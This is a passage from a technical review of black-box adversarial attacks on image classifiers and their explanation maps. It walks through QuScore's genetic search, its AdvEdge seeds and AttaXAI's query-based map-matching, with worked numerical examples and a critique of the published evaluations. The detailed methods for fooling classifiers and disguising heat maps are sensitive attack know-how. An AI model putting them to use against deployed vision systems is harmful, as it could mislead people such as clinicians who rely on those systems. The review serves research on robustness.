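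That figure comes from Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, whose own attack starts from six copies of the image, each with random noise inside the allowed box. If the attacker wants class $t$, the fitness of an image $x$ is

$$F(x) = \log f_t(x) - \log \sum_{c \neq t} f_c(x)$$

which rises as the classifier shifts probability towards $t$. The fittest image passes unchanged into the next generation. Five children fill the other places, and fitter images have a better chance of becoming parents. Each child takes every pixel value from one parent or the other and receives fresh noise on some of them, and the algorithm then pulls it back into the box. The attack stops when the fittest image gets the label $t$.

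Alzantot and colleagues chose a population of six because each member requires a query in every generation. A larger population needs fewer generations but more queries, and six was a reasonable compromise in a trial on 20 images. Against Inception-v3, the basic version still took a median of 97,493 queries. They cut this to 11,081 by evolving the noise on a coarser grid and reducing the mutation whenever progress stalled.

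Inman Harvey's microbial genetic algorithm of 2009 is simpler. It picks two members of the population at random, compares them, overwrites part of the loser with values from the winner, and then mutates the loser. The name refers to bacteria, which can pass genes to living neighbours. The algorithm needs no separate rule to protect the best member, because the best member wins every comparison.

*MGAAttack* (2020) applied Harvey's algorithm to adversarial images and combined it with a transfer attack. It searched a discrete set of perturbations instead of a continuous range, and needed only 16 queries against VGG-19, another standard classifier. The first version of QuScore appeared in a 2022 conference poster by Abdukhamidov, Juraev and colleagues, *Black-box and Target-specific Attack Against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*. They used AdvEdge to supply the starting population, so that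 the search would begin from images that already had normal-looking maps.

### Making five seeds on a source model

Abdukhamidov and colleagues use ResNet-50 or DenseNet-169 as the source model, with CAM or GRAD as the explainer. They run AdvEdge for its usual 300 iterations in steps of one brightness level, changing no pixel value by more than eight levels in total. The weight $\lambda$ on the map term is 0.204 for CAM and 0.007 for GRAD. This stage requires no queries because it runs entirely on the attacker's own machine.

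The algorithm uses AdvEdge to generate five seeds but does not specify what makes them different, and crossover has no effect on identical parents. One way to vary the seeds would be to start each AdvEdge run from a different random point in the box, as Mądry and colleagues did with PGD.

The poster also gives a formula for turning the seeds into a population, which the later papers omit. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ a seed, each value $j$ of the perturbation becomes

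$$\delta[j] = \begin{cases} -\varepsilon & x'[j] < x[j] \\ +\varepsilon & x'[j] \ge x[j] \end{cases}$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 8$ and a pixel has brightness 120. The formula gives $-8$ if AdvEdge lowered the brightness to 117, and $+8$ if AdvEdge raised it to 121 or left it unchanged.

Every perturbation in the population therefore sits at a corner of the box, with each value pushed as far as the limit allows. This makes sense for fooling the classifier because the class score is roughly linear close to the image, and the best point in a box for a linear function is always a corner.

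It makes less sense for hiding the attack. AdvEdge restricts its changes to edges, but the formula, taken literally, turns "no change" into $+8$, so a clear sky would become eight levels brighter. Rounding also alters the image whose attribution map AdvEdge matched to the original, which may damage the map before the search begins.

The 2023 and 2025 papers probably still include this step, because their pseudocode and average query counts on ImageNet match the poster's (438.24 against Inception-v3, for example, with CAM and ResNet as the source). If the later versions instead kept AdvEdge's raw differences, the edge restriction would still hold, because an unchanged pixel would have a perturbation of zero, which neither crossover nor mutation could alter.

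Either way, the algorithm must evolve the perturbation and not the image, although the later papers call the population "adversarial samples". Mutation flips signs, and flipping the sign of a pixel's brightness would turn 120 into $-120$, which is not a valid brightness. If the same pixel has a perturbation of $+8$, flipping it to $-8$ moves the pixel from 128 to 112, and both values are inside the box.

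### One generation on the target

The attacker adds each of the five perturbations to the image and sends the results to the target, which takes five queries. If the target mislabels any of them, the attack is over. This is what happened in the median case. Otherwise the search begins, with the cross-entropy loss as its fitness function:

$$L(x+\delta,\, y) = -\log f_y(x+\delta)$$

Here $y$ is the original label and $f_y$ is the probability the target model assigns to it. Fitness rises as $f_y$ falls. Unlike GenAttack, which needs a specific wrong label, QuScore succeeds with any wrong label.

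A generation then runs as follows:

1. Pick two members of the population at random.
2. Name the one with higher fitness the winner and the other the loser.
3. Build a child value by value. For each value, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and copy the winner's value if the number is below 0.7 and the loser's if it isn't.
4. Flip the sign of each of the child's values with probability 0.0001.
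5. Add the child to the original image and send it to the target. If the label is wrong, stop.
6. Otherwise put the child in the loser's place and start again.

In symbols, let $S_{cr}$ be an array of ones and zeros in which each entry is 1 with probability 0.7, and let $S_{mr}$ be the same with probability 0.0001. Crossover and mutation are then

$$\delta_{\text{child}} = S_{cr} \otimes \delta_{\text{winner}} + (1 - S_{cr}) \otimes \delta_{\text{loser}}, \qquad \delta_{\text{child}} \leftarrow (1 - 2S_{mr}) \otimes \delta_{\text{child}}$$

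where $\otimes$ multiplies value by value. The child replaces the loser even if it scores worse than the loser did.

Each generation needs only one new query, since the response that includes the child's label also includes its score. The pseudocode calls the fitness function on both parents in every generation, so a program that followed it literally, without storing earlier scores, would make three queries instead of one. Abdukhamidov and colleagues allowed up to 50,000 queries per image.

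### A six-value example

Take an "image" of six values, $x = (120, 64, 200, 33, 90, 151)$, with $\varepsilon = 8$ and a target that has only two classes. To make the arithmetic easy to check, let the target's probability for the original class be $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, with

$$s = 1.5 + 0.4\sigma_1 - 0.3\sigma_2 + 0.2\sigma_3 + 0.5\sigma_4 - 0.1\sigma_5 + 0.3\sigma_6$$

where $\sigma_j$ is $+1$ if the perturbation raises value $j$ and $-1$ if it lowers it. The attacker sees $p$ but not this formula. Suppose stage one produced these seeds:

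| Seed | Perturbation | $p$ | Fitness, $-\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8, −8, +8, −8, +8, −8 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| B | −8, +8, +8, −8, −8, +8 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| C | +8, +8, +8, −8, −8, −8 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| D | −8, −8, +8, +8, −8, −8 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| E | −8, −8, +8, −8, +8, +8 | 0.79 | 0.24 |

All five probabilities are above 0.5, so no seed changes the label. The algorithm draws A and B at random. B has the higher fitness, so B is the winner and A the loser.

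For crossover, suppose the six random numbers are 0.12, 0.55, 0.81, 0.33, 0.64 and 0.92. The third and sixth are above 0.7, so the child takes those two values from A and the rest from B, which gives $(-8, +8, +8, -8, -8, -8)$. Mutation then draws six more random numbers and flips a sign wherever the number is below 0.0001. The chance of at least one flip among six values is about 0.06%, so we assume there is none.

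The attacker sends the image $(112, 72, 208, 25, 82, 143)$. The target returns $p = 0.57$, which is better than either parent's value, but it still assigns the original label. The child replaces A, so the next generation starts with the child, B, C, D and E. The attacker has used six queries. D, the weakest of the five, remains because the algorithm didn't draw it.

The third value is $+8$ in every seed. Crossover only copies values from the parents, so it can never produce a $-8$ there. The best perturbation it could assemble from these seeds is $(-8, +8, +8, -8, +8, -8)$, which gives $p = 0.52$, so the attack would fail. If mutation had flipped the third value of the child above, $p$ would have been 0.48 and the label would have changed, but that flip happens in only one child out of 10,000.

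### The same search on a real image

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a mutation rate of 0.0001 flips about 15 of them per child. A 32 by 32 image has 3,072 values, and the same rate flips an average of 0.3 per child, so about three children in four have no mutation. On images of that size, GenAttack mutates 5% of values, or roughly 154 per child.

Crossover contributes most to the search at first, but it soon makes the members of the population too similar for it to have much effect. A child differs from the winner in only about 30% of the places where its parents differed. A population of five contains ten pairs, and each generation removes about 70% of the differences from one of them. If chance alone decided the winners and there were no mutation, the average difference between members would fall by about 7% per generation. It would halve roughly every ten generations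 and fall to 1% of its initial value after about 65.

From then on the five members are near-copies of each other, and the search just flips a few signs and keeps the best result so far. Even before that, values on which all the seeds agreed could change only through sign flips. The seeds probably agree on many values, since they come from the same attack on the same image. If the population follows the poster's formula, these include every value that AdvEdge left untouched. QuScore is therefore best seen as a transfer attack with a limited search attached, which can make only small repairs to poor seeds.

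### The reasons for a small population

Abdukhamidov and colleagues argue that their attack has fewer acceptable perturbations to choose from than an ordinary one because the map must also look normal, and that a large population would therefore take longer to run and converge. They use a population of five but don't report a comparison with other sizes.

GenAttack's reason for using a small population applies only partly to QuScore, because GenAttack scores a whole new generation every time, whereas QuScore scores one child. Doubling QuScore's population to ten would add five queries at the start. It would also slow the loss of variety from about 7% per generation to 1.6%, by the same calculation as before. That could help on images where the search runs for thousands of queries, though it would double the number of queries when one of the first five seeds already works.

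### Pairing a strong parent with a weak one

Many genetic algorithms favour fit parents. Abdukhamidov and colleagues worry that this would produce images that fool the classifier well but have suspicious-looking explanations. They say mixing a stronger sample with a weaker one helps keep the perturbation in areas that matter to the target classifier and its explainer.

This argument is weak. The algorithm draws two members of the population at random, so the lower-scoring one isn't necessarily weak. The pair could even be the two fittest. A low score means only that the target is still confident in the original label, so it doesn't measure how good the map is. Abdukhamidov and colleagues provide no evidence that the lower-scoring member of a pair tends to have the better map.

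The choice of parents also doesn't determine where the perturbation goes. Crossover copies each value to the same position in the child, so a pixel that is unperturbed in both parents stays unperturbed in the child, whichever parent is fitter.

The pairing wasn't really designed for explainers either. The 2022 poster presents the random draw, the winner and the loser simply as how the microbial genetic algorithm works. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023), a shorter paper on the same attack, describes the same draw as a difference from traditional genetic algorithms and adds the reason about explainers.

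### The search never looks at a map

The cross-entropy fitness uses the image, the original label and the target's probability for that label, but has no term for the attribution map. The stopping test doesn't use the map either and checks only whether the label has changed. The search therefore treats two children with equal scores as equally good, even if one leaves the map intact and the other scrambles it.

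The attacker couldn't check the target's map in any case, because the 2023 threat model allows access to the classifier's output but not to the explainer. The explainer $g$ appears only once in the pseudocode, in the first line, where AdvEdge uses it on the source model. Unlike QuScore, some evolution strategies do use the target's map.

Any similarity between the maps therefore has to come from the seeds, and later steps can weaken it. AdvEdge matches the map on the source model, but the poster's formula then rounds the perturbation, and crossover mixes it with others. Even if two perturbations each preserve a map, their mixture may not, because the map isn't a linear function of the perturbation. The user also sees a map of a different network, possibly from a different explainer, and Zhang and colleagues found that disguises transfer poorly between explainers even on the same classifier.

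There is an easy way to give the search some information about maps without extra queries. The attacker still has the source model $f'$ and could use the fitness

$$-\log f_y(x+\delta) - \lambda\,\|g(x+\delta; f') - m\|_2^2$$

where $m$ is the source model's map of the original image. The second term costs only computing time on the attacker's machine. It wouldn't guarantee a good map on the target, but it would at least penalise children that lose the disguise on the source. QuScore doesn't include it.

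### What the journal version changes

The 2025 article has the same algorithm, with a crossover rate of 0.7, a mutation rate of 0.0001, a population of five and cross-entropy alone as the fitness function. It calls the winner and loser "alpha" and "omega", and uses "opaque" instead of "black-box".

Abdukhamidov and colleagues now give a more detailed threat model, in which the attacker receives a probability or score for every class. The attacker may know the general type of data the target was trained on, but not the particular dataset, and can use public data to train a source model and its explainers. The article also adds results from comparisons with other attacks and from a test against adversarially trained models, but these don't change the procedure.

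QuScore's genetic search on the target model optimises only the classifier's score. AdvEdge's objective on the source model is both to fool the classifier and to preserve the interpretation. The article therefore overstates the method when it credits QuScore as a whole with a "dual optimization objective".

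## What the genetic-algorithm results show and leave untested

Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested QuScore on 3,000 photographs, 1,000 each from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The CIFAR pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, with 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. They used only photographs that the target labelled correctly with more than 60% confidence. The targets were Inception-v3, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, all convolutional networks. When ResNet-50 or DenseNet-169 was the source model, the other three networks were the targets.

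| Images | Target | Success | Average queries | Average confidence in the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 95% | 363–480 | 0.42–0.46 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-169 | 99–100% | 210–232 | 0.49–0.52 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 100% | 189 | 0.54–0.55 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 100% | 158–180 | 0.41–0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | All four | 100% | 53–155 | 0.48–0.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | All four | 100% | 67–170 | 0.50–0.58 |

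Each range covers the source models and both explainers, CAM and GRAD. The overall average is about 150 queries, against a limit of 50,000 per image.

Abdukhamidov and colleagues compared attribution maps by converting them to black and white at nine brightness thresholds and averaging the intersection over union (IoU) across thresholds. The median IoU between the original and altered maps was above 0.8. For GRAD it was above 0.9 on all three datasets. For CAM it was above 0.9 on ResNet and DenseNet but varied more on VGG and Inception. On average, 69% of the finished images also fooled a network that had not been used in the attack.

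Abdukhamidov and colleagues' shorter 2023 paper covers only CAM with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. Its average query counts, 209.76 and 188.53, match the longer paper's to two decimal places, so they almost certainly come from the same runs, and the shorter paper doesn't count as a replication.

### A median of five queries

The median number of queries is five in every setting, just enough to test the initial population. Therefore, in at least half of the successful attacks, one of the five AdvEdge seeds fooled the target before any crossover or mutation.

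A minority of hard images produces the much higher averages. For example, the average is 438 queries for Inception-v3 with CAM when ResNet is the source. If exactly half of the successful attacks took five queries, the other half must have averaged about 870. If four fifths took five queries, the remaining fifth must have averaged about 2,170. Abdukhamidov and colleagues don't report the distribution, so we can't tell how many images needed the genetic search or how long it usually ran.

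The averages also seem to leave out failed attacks. On Inception-v3, the attack failed on 5% of images. If each failure used the full 50,000 queries, including them would add about 2,500 queries to the average. An attacker who can't tell in advance which images the attack will fail on would then make about 2,900 queries per image on average, more than six times the reported figure.

The transfer results also suggest that the seeds account for most of the attack's success. The share of finished images that fooled a further network on the first try ranged from 48% to 85%, depending on the networks and the collection. At least half of those images were unmodified seeds. These rates probably overstate how well a fresh seed would do, since every image had already fooled one unfamiliar network.

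The genetic algorithm raises the attack's success rate from an unknown starting level to 95% or more, but a simpler search might have done as well from such good starting images. Testing this would require one run with mutation alone and another with the full genetic algorithm and random starting images.

### Other attacks that start from a source model

Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, measured how effective an attack can be when only a source model guides it. Their method computes the gradient of the loss on the source model, moves the image a fixed distance along it, and queries the target for its scores. If the target's loss improves, the attack keeps the change and repeats. If neither that direction nor its opposite improves the loss, the attack tries random combinations of the source's class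 gradients until one does.

With ResNet-152 as the source model, the attack by Lord and colleagues took a median of 6 queries against VGG-16, 4 against ResNet-50 and 18 against Inception-v3, and at least 98.6% of attacks succeeded. When they removed the random fallback and used only the source's loss gradient, the success rate fell to 59%, 76% and 38%. With four source models, the gradients alone succeeded on 99%, 97% and 80% of images. The QuScore evaluation lacks this kind of control, which would show how many attacks succeed with the seeds alone and how many need the genetic search.

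Lord and colleagues cap the total (Euclidean) length of the perturbation at $\sqrt{0.001D}$ for an image with $D$ values, or about 12.3 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. This limit is about the same size as QuScore's, which lets every value move by up to 8 levels out of 255, for a maximum length of 12.2. It therefore allows every perturbation QuScore allows, and it also lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few places. Their lower query counts on Inception show that a median in single figures is ordinary for this kind of attack. The counts don't prove that QuScore's search is inefficient, because Lord and colleagues made no attempt to preserve an attribution map. They report only medians because they consider averages inappropriate for such long-tailed results.

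A more recent attack shows the same split between easy and hard images. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, to compute a single perturbation that pushes almost any image towards a chosen class. They then started from that perturbation in a search that uses only the labels the target model returns. Against ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on half of the images within 12 queries, but the average was 2,350. That is 78% fewer than the 10,522 queries the same search averaged without the CLIP perturbation. The perturbation could change each pixel by up to 16 levels, twice QuScore's limit.

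A source model helps much less when it differs from the target. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran the attack from Lord and colleagues with an adversarially trained ConvNeXt, a later convolutional design, as the source. With a limit of 4 levels per pixel and 20,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 72% of images against VGG-19, 42% against ResNet-50 and 24% against a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. On ResNet-50 it used an average of 12,217 queries. Both the source and the perturbation limit differed from those in the original experiments, so it is unclear from these results how much each contributed to the drop.

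QuScore had more favourable conditions, because its ImageNet sources and targets were all convolutional networks trained on the same photographs. Xu and colleagues point out that attackers rarely have a source model trained on the target's own data, although most research on transfer assumes they do. The median of five queries may therefore not hold against a commercial service.

### Whether the attack kept the maps normal

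QuScore's maps have high IoU scores, but the 2023 experiments don't show that the attack is responsible for them. Abdukhamidov and colleagues call a direct implementation of the microbial genetic algorithm ineffective "in terms of model interpretation" but give no IoU scores for it.

A fair test would need four sets of images for the same targets. Two would start from AdvEdge seeds and two from plain PGD seeds, which ignore the map, and the genetic search would be run on only one set of each pair. If the plain seeds also scored above 0.8, AdvEdge's map term would have contributed little on the target.

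This could well happen, because QuScore accepts any wrong label. ImageNet has many classes that differ only slightly, and Xu and colleagues give "hen", "rooster" and "partridge" as an example. If an attack changes the label from "hen" to "partridge", a heat map would highlight the same bird in either case. Zhang and colleagues gave ADV² the harder task of reaching a randomly chosen class, which is usually quite unlike the object in the picture.

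Averaging IoU over nine thresholds may also raise the reported IoU, because it mixes easy comparisons with harder ones. At a low threshold, the highlighted region can cover most of the image. Two regions that each cover 90% of an image must overlap on at least 80% of it, so their IoU is at least 0.8 wherever they lie.

The scores for GRAD are the hardest to explain. Even with full access, ADV² raised GRAD's IoU only a little above 0.5, yet QuScore's median for GRAD is above 0.9 without access to the target's explainer. Abdukhamidov and colleagues themselves describe GRAD as difficult to deceive.

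Accepting any wrong label could account for part of this difference. The scoring program may also have counted matching dark pixels as overlap. GRAD maps often have a few bright points on a dark background. If the brightest 1% of pixels in two maps lie in completely different places, their IoU is 0, but the two black-and-white pictures agree on 98% of pixels, so such a program would report a very high score. We don't know that this happened, but scoring plain PGD images with the same program would show whether it did.

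QuScore's success rate also doesn't take the maps into account, because Abdukhamidov and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the label is wrong. Suppose an attack fools the classifier on 95 of 100 images, and the median IoU of those 95 is 0.8. Only about 48 of the 100 images then have both a wrong label and a map that scores 0.8 or more. A person checking the heat maps might notice something odd about many of the others. The share of images with both a wrong label and an IoU at or above a stated cut-off would measure what the attack is supposed to achieve.

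### Low confidence in the wrong label

The classifiers gave the wrong class an average confidence of only 0.41 to 0.58 under QuScore, compared with at least 0.98 under ADV². QuScore's search stops as soon as the label changes, so it does not move the input further from the decision boundary. Abdukhamidov and colleagues acknowledge the low confidence as a limitation and suggest changing the objective to reward confidence in the wrong class.

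Every photograph in the experiment started with a confidence above 0.60, so a service that referred anything below 0.60 to a human reviewer would have passed all the originals and stopped many of the altered versions. In real use, this rule would also stop some ordinary photographs, but the 2023 results don't show that QuScore could get past it.

An attacker may also need one particular wrong label. To make a skin clinic's classifier miss a cancer, for example, the attacker needs the label "benign", and a switch from one type of cancer to another would be useless. *SingleADV* (2024), a later attack from the same group, aims at a specified class. Its average success rate is 74%, with a confidence above 77% on the images that succeed. The two attacks use different methods, so the gap between 74% and QuScore's 95 to 100% doesn't measure how much choosing the label lowers the success rate. Still,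 QuScore's success rate is a poor guide to how often an attacker could get a specific label.

### Fewer queries with a defence than without

Abdukhamidov and colleagues also tested four preprocessing defences on Inception-v3 and VGG-19: random resizing and padding, coarser brightness levels, median smoothing, and JPEG compression. QuScore still succeeded on 81 to 100% of images, with an average of 137 queries and, again, a median of five. They conclude that the defences had no significant impact.

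Some of these results are odd, such as QuScore needing fewer queries against a defended classifier. Against Inception-v3 on ImageNet, with CAM and ResNet as the source, it needed 438 queries on average without a defence and 188 with random resizing, while its success rate fell from 95% to 82%. The averages appear to cover successful attacks only, so they may have dropped because the hardest images, which would have needed long searches, became failures. Random resizing also makes the classifier's answer vary from one query to the next, so an image close to the decision boundary will sooner or later get a wrong label by chance, and the attack will count as a success.

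Neither effect explains the result for median smoothing, which involves no randomness. With it, the average fell to 287 queries and the success rate rose slightly, to 96%. The smoothing may have damaged the photographs enough to make the classifier less accurate, which would help the attacker. Xu and colleagues found that one defence, which tries to clean each image before classifying it, cut accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 70% to 32%.

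Abdukhamidov and colleagues' results show that these four filters wouldn't reliably stop QuScore, but not how many of the wrong labels QuScore caused. To separate those errors from ones caused by the filters, they would need to run the original photographs through each filter and report how many the classifier then got wrong.

### What people would notice

In the 2023 paper, the visual quality of the images and maps is judged from selected examples. The paper includes no study with human participants, although the attack preserves the map to deceive a person.

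The altered ImageNet photographs may be easier to spot than the examples suggest. QuScore's average noise rate on ImageNet, which is one minus a standard similarity score, is about 0.20. Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 results for AutoAttack, a white-box attack that changes most of the picture by up to 4 levels, correspond to a noise rate of 0.045. The noise rate grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's size when the perturbation is small, so the same attack at QuScore's limit of 8 levels would have a noise rate of about 0.18. QuScore's images are therefore about as noisy as they would be if the perturbation covered the whole photograph at full strength. This fits the formula on the 2022 poster, which changes every pixel, better than it fits a perturbation confined to edges.

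Wang and colleagues also asked 30 people to compare altered images with the originals. The participants judged 38 of 50 AutoAttack images from ImageNet and 32 of 50 from CIFAR-10 to be indistinguishable from the originals, so about a quarter of the ImageNet images were noticeable at half of QuScore's limit. In a study by Xu and colleagues, ten volunteers with expertise in adversarial robustness found no visible perturbation in 64.5% of images at a limit of 16 levels, although they rated nearly all the images as normal.

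Neither study showed participants a heat map, so we don't know what IoU a dermatologist would accept as normal, or whether a careful reader of heat maps would catch more of these attacks than someone who saw only the photograph.

### Hardened models and newer networks

None of the targets in the 2023 experiments had gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. The 2025 journal version adds a test of this kind. Other attacks have succeeded much less often against defended networks. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded on every image against an ordinary network but on only 14 to 21% against three adversarially trained ones. Xu and colleagues' perturbation succeeded on about 15 to 30% of CIFAR-10 images against networks hardened in various ways, compared with an average of 97% against ordinary networks. QuScore's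 100% success on CIFAR-10 was measured on undefended models and would probably be much lower against a hardened one.

Another limitation is that all four target networks are old convolutional designs, with ImageNet accuracies between 71% and 78%. Vision transformers may respond differently to seeds from ResNet-50 or DenseNet-169. Xu and colleagues tested several earlier transfer attacks with ResNet-50 as the source and a chosen target class. One of the strongest succeeded on 82% of images against other ResNets, but on only 27% against one family of vision transformers and 34% against another, the Swin family. Their own CLIP-based perturbation reached 63% and 41% on the same two families. Transformers can therefore be attacked, but the attacker may need a better source than an old convolutional network. CAM would also have to be replaced as the explainer, because it depends on a final convolutional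 layer.

### Follow-ups and independent evidence

Abdukhamidov and colleagues report similar headline results in the 2025 journal version, with success above 95% and average transfer of 69%, again on four convolutional networks and two explainers. Later that year, Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2025) attacked vision transformers coupled with explainers in *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation*. This extends the group's work to newer networks, but it isn't an independent check on the QuScore results.

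Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, describe their work as the first attempt to attack an IDLS without white-box access. The 2023 QuScore paper still calls the black-box setting "an unexplored field", which was no longer quite true. More than one group has therefore studied these attacks, but nobody outside the QuScore group appears to have repeated its experiments.

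The case that QuScore fools classifiers doesn't depend much on such a replication, because Lord and colleagues independently found that a similar source model makes ordinary image classifiers easy to fool with very few queries. The evidence that QuScore also fools the target's explainer is much weaker, since it consists of one group's IoU scores, with no scores for ordinary transferred images to compare them with.

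## Changing the explanation by querying it

QuScore has no access to the target's attribution map, so it cannot correct a map that goes wrong. If a service returns a map with every prediction, an attacker can measure how each change to the image affects the map and keep the changes that help. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) introduces AttaXAI, an attack that uses this feedback to change the map while keeping the label the same. For example, the service still labels a photograph of a dog "dog" but returns the heat map of a different photograph.

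Dombrowski and colleagues had already changed explanations with full access to the network. In their survey, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek note that most attacks on explanations assume the model is a neural network, for instance to use its gradients. AttaXAI is an exception because it needs only the class scores and the map returned with each query.

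### A fitness function that includes the map

Let $x$ be the image the attacker alters and $x_t$ another image, whose map the attacker wants to imitate. AttaXAI looks for an altered image $x_{\text{adv}}$ with a low value of

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{\text{adv}}) = \alpha\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x_t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|f(x_{\text{adv}}) - f(x)\|_2^2$$

Here $g$ is the map and $f$ is the full list of class scores. The first term falls as the map approaches the target map. The second rises if any class score moves away from its original value, so it helps preserve the classifier's whole output as well as the top label. On ImageNet, Tamam and colleagues set $\alpha = 10^{11}$ and $\beta = 10^6$. The weight on the map is so large because the map values are tiny.

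They also want the altered image to look like the original, but the fitness function has no term for this, and the attack sets no fixed limit on how much a pixel may change. The image stays close to the original only because the search starts there and takes small steps.

### Estimating a gradient from random samples

An attacker with full access would compute the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ and step downhill. AttaXAI estimates this gradient with an evolution strategy, a relative of the genetic algorithm that has no crossover. Its population is a cloud of random images around the current one, $\hat{x}$. In each generation, the attacker draws $\lambda$ images $z_1, \dots, z_\lambda$ by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to $\hat{x}$, sends them all to the service, and computes the loss of each from the returned scores and map. The estimate is

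$$\nabla_{\hat{x}}\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(z)] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{k=1}^{\lambda} \mathcal{L}(z_k)\,\frac{z_k - \hat{x}}{\sigma^2}$$

The fraction is the derivative of the log of the Gaussian density with respect to its centre. The formula multiplies each random displacement by the resulting loss, and the average of these products points towards higher loss. The attacker moves $\hat{x}$ in the opposite direction and draws new samples around it. AttaXAI adjusts $\sigma$ by a similar formula and shrinks its step size by 0.1% after every generation.

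Take an "image" of two pixels with brightness 100 and 60. The target map is (0.8, 0.2), the original class scores are (0.9, 0.1), and $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 10$ and $\sigma = 2$. Suppose the attacker draws four samples and they happen to fall at the corners of a square:

| Change to the pixels | Returned map | Returned scores | Map term | Prediction term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
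| −2, +2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| +2, −2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| −2, −2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

For the first pixel, the estimate is $2 \times (0.32 - 0.72 + 0.38 - 0.50)/16 = -0.065$, where 16 is $\lambda\sigma^2$. For the second, it is $2 \times (0.32 + 0.72 - 0.38 - 0.50)/16 = 0.02$. The loss therefore falls if the first pixel gets brighter and the second darker. With a step size of 20, the image moves from (100, 60) to (101.3, 59.6).

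Without the prediction term, the third loss would be 0.18 and the image would move further in the same direction, to (101.8, 59.1). That sample had the best map of the four, but it also disturbed the class scores, and the prediction term made the attack more cautious. (The published pseudocode adds the gradient estimate instead of subtracting it, which would raise the loss. This is presumably a misprint, since Tamam and colleagues set out to minimise it.)

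### How well AttaXAI worked

Tamam and colleagues tested five explanation methods on four combinations of network and dataset. For each setting, they drew 100 random pairs of images, used one image's explanation map as the target and altered the other image, using at most 50,000 queries per pair.

One of the five methods was the plain gradient map. Gradient × input multiplies that map by the pixel values, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from the class score, dividing it among the units in each layer. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and distributes the difference.

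Every altered image kept its label. The table shows which maps ended up closest to their targets and which stayed furthest away.

| Network and images | Easiest to change | Hardest to change |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Gradient, guided backpropagation | DeepLIFT, LRP, gradient × input |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Gradient | Guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT |
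| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |

The plain gradient map was the easiest to change in every case. Tamam and colleagues also conclude that guided backpropagation is the most robust method, but on Inception-v3 it was among the weakest. Their ranking also compares final distances without adjusting for each method's starting distance. If two guided-backpropagation maps usually differ more than two gradient maps do, the same relative reduction in distance would leave guided backpropagation with a larger final distance, making it look more robust than it is.

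The paper reports average distances but no success rate, because it doesn't define how close a map must get to count as a success. On VGG-16 with ImageNet, most runs reached a mean squared error of about $10^{-10}$, or about $10^{-9}$ for guided backpropagation. How close a match these errors represent depends on the scale of the maps. If the values in a map of 224 by 224 pixels add up to 1, the average pixel is only 0.00002. A typical pixel is then off by half the average value at an error of $10^{-10}$, and by about one and a half times the average at $10^{-9}$. The example pictures closely resemble their targets. But Tamam and colleagues observed that a smaller distance doesn't always make a more convincing map, and they call for a better measure.

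On VGG-16 with ImageNet, increasing the number of queries from 10,000 to 50,000 cut the map's average error by a third, from $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$ to $7.9 \times 10^{-10}$, but more than tripled the mean squared difference between the altered image and the original, from 0.010 to 0.033. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.033 corresponds to a typical change of 46 brightness levels out of 255, which anybody would notice. If the values were normalised in the usual way for these networks, the change is about 10 levels. The second reading fits better with Tamam and colleagues' description of the perturbation as barely noticeable, but 10 levels is still more than the 8 that QuScore allows.

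### Why matching a map takes so many queries

QuScore needs about 150 queries on average, according to Abdukhamidov and colleagues, while AttaXAI has a budget of 50,000. Much of this gap comes from the attacks' different goals. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes the loss that most score-based attacks use as a single margin between the top class and its strongest competitor. Once the margin drops below zero, the label has changed and the attack can stop. An attacker who wants to copy an explanation map has to move thousands of values towards their targets while keeping the class scores fixed, and has no natural stopping point.

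The map also gives a poorer signal than the scores, because in a ReLU network a plain gradient map changes only when the image crosses a kink, as Sarpong and Commey also note. AttaXAI addresses this by averaging over copies of the image with random noise added, some of which lie beyond nearby kinks. The average changes smoothly even though the map doesn't, so the noise serves roughly the same purpose as softplus did for Dombrowski and colleagues.

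Sampling is also an inefficient way to find a direction in a large space. Suppose an attacker draws 100 images per generation around a colour photograph with 150,528 values. Even if the loss were linear near the photograph, the estimated gradient would typically lie about 88.5 degrees from the true one. Each step would still make a little progress on average, and the budget would allow 500 steps. Attacks that estimate the gradient of a class score have the same difficulty, but they can stop as soon as the label changes.

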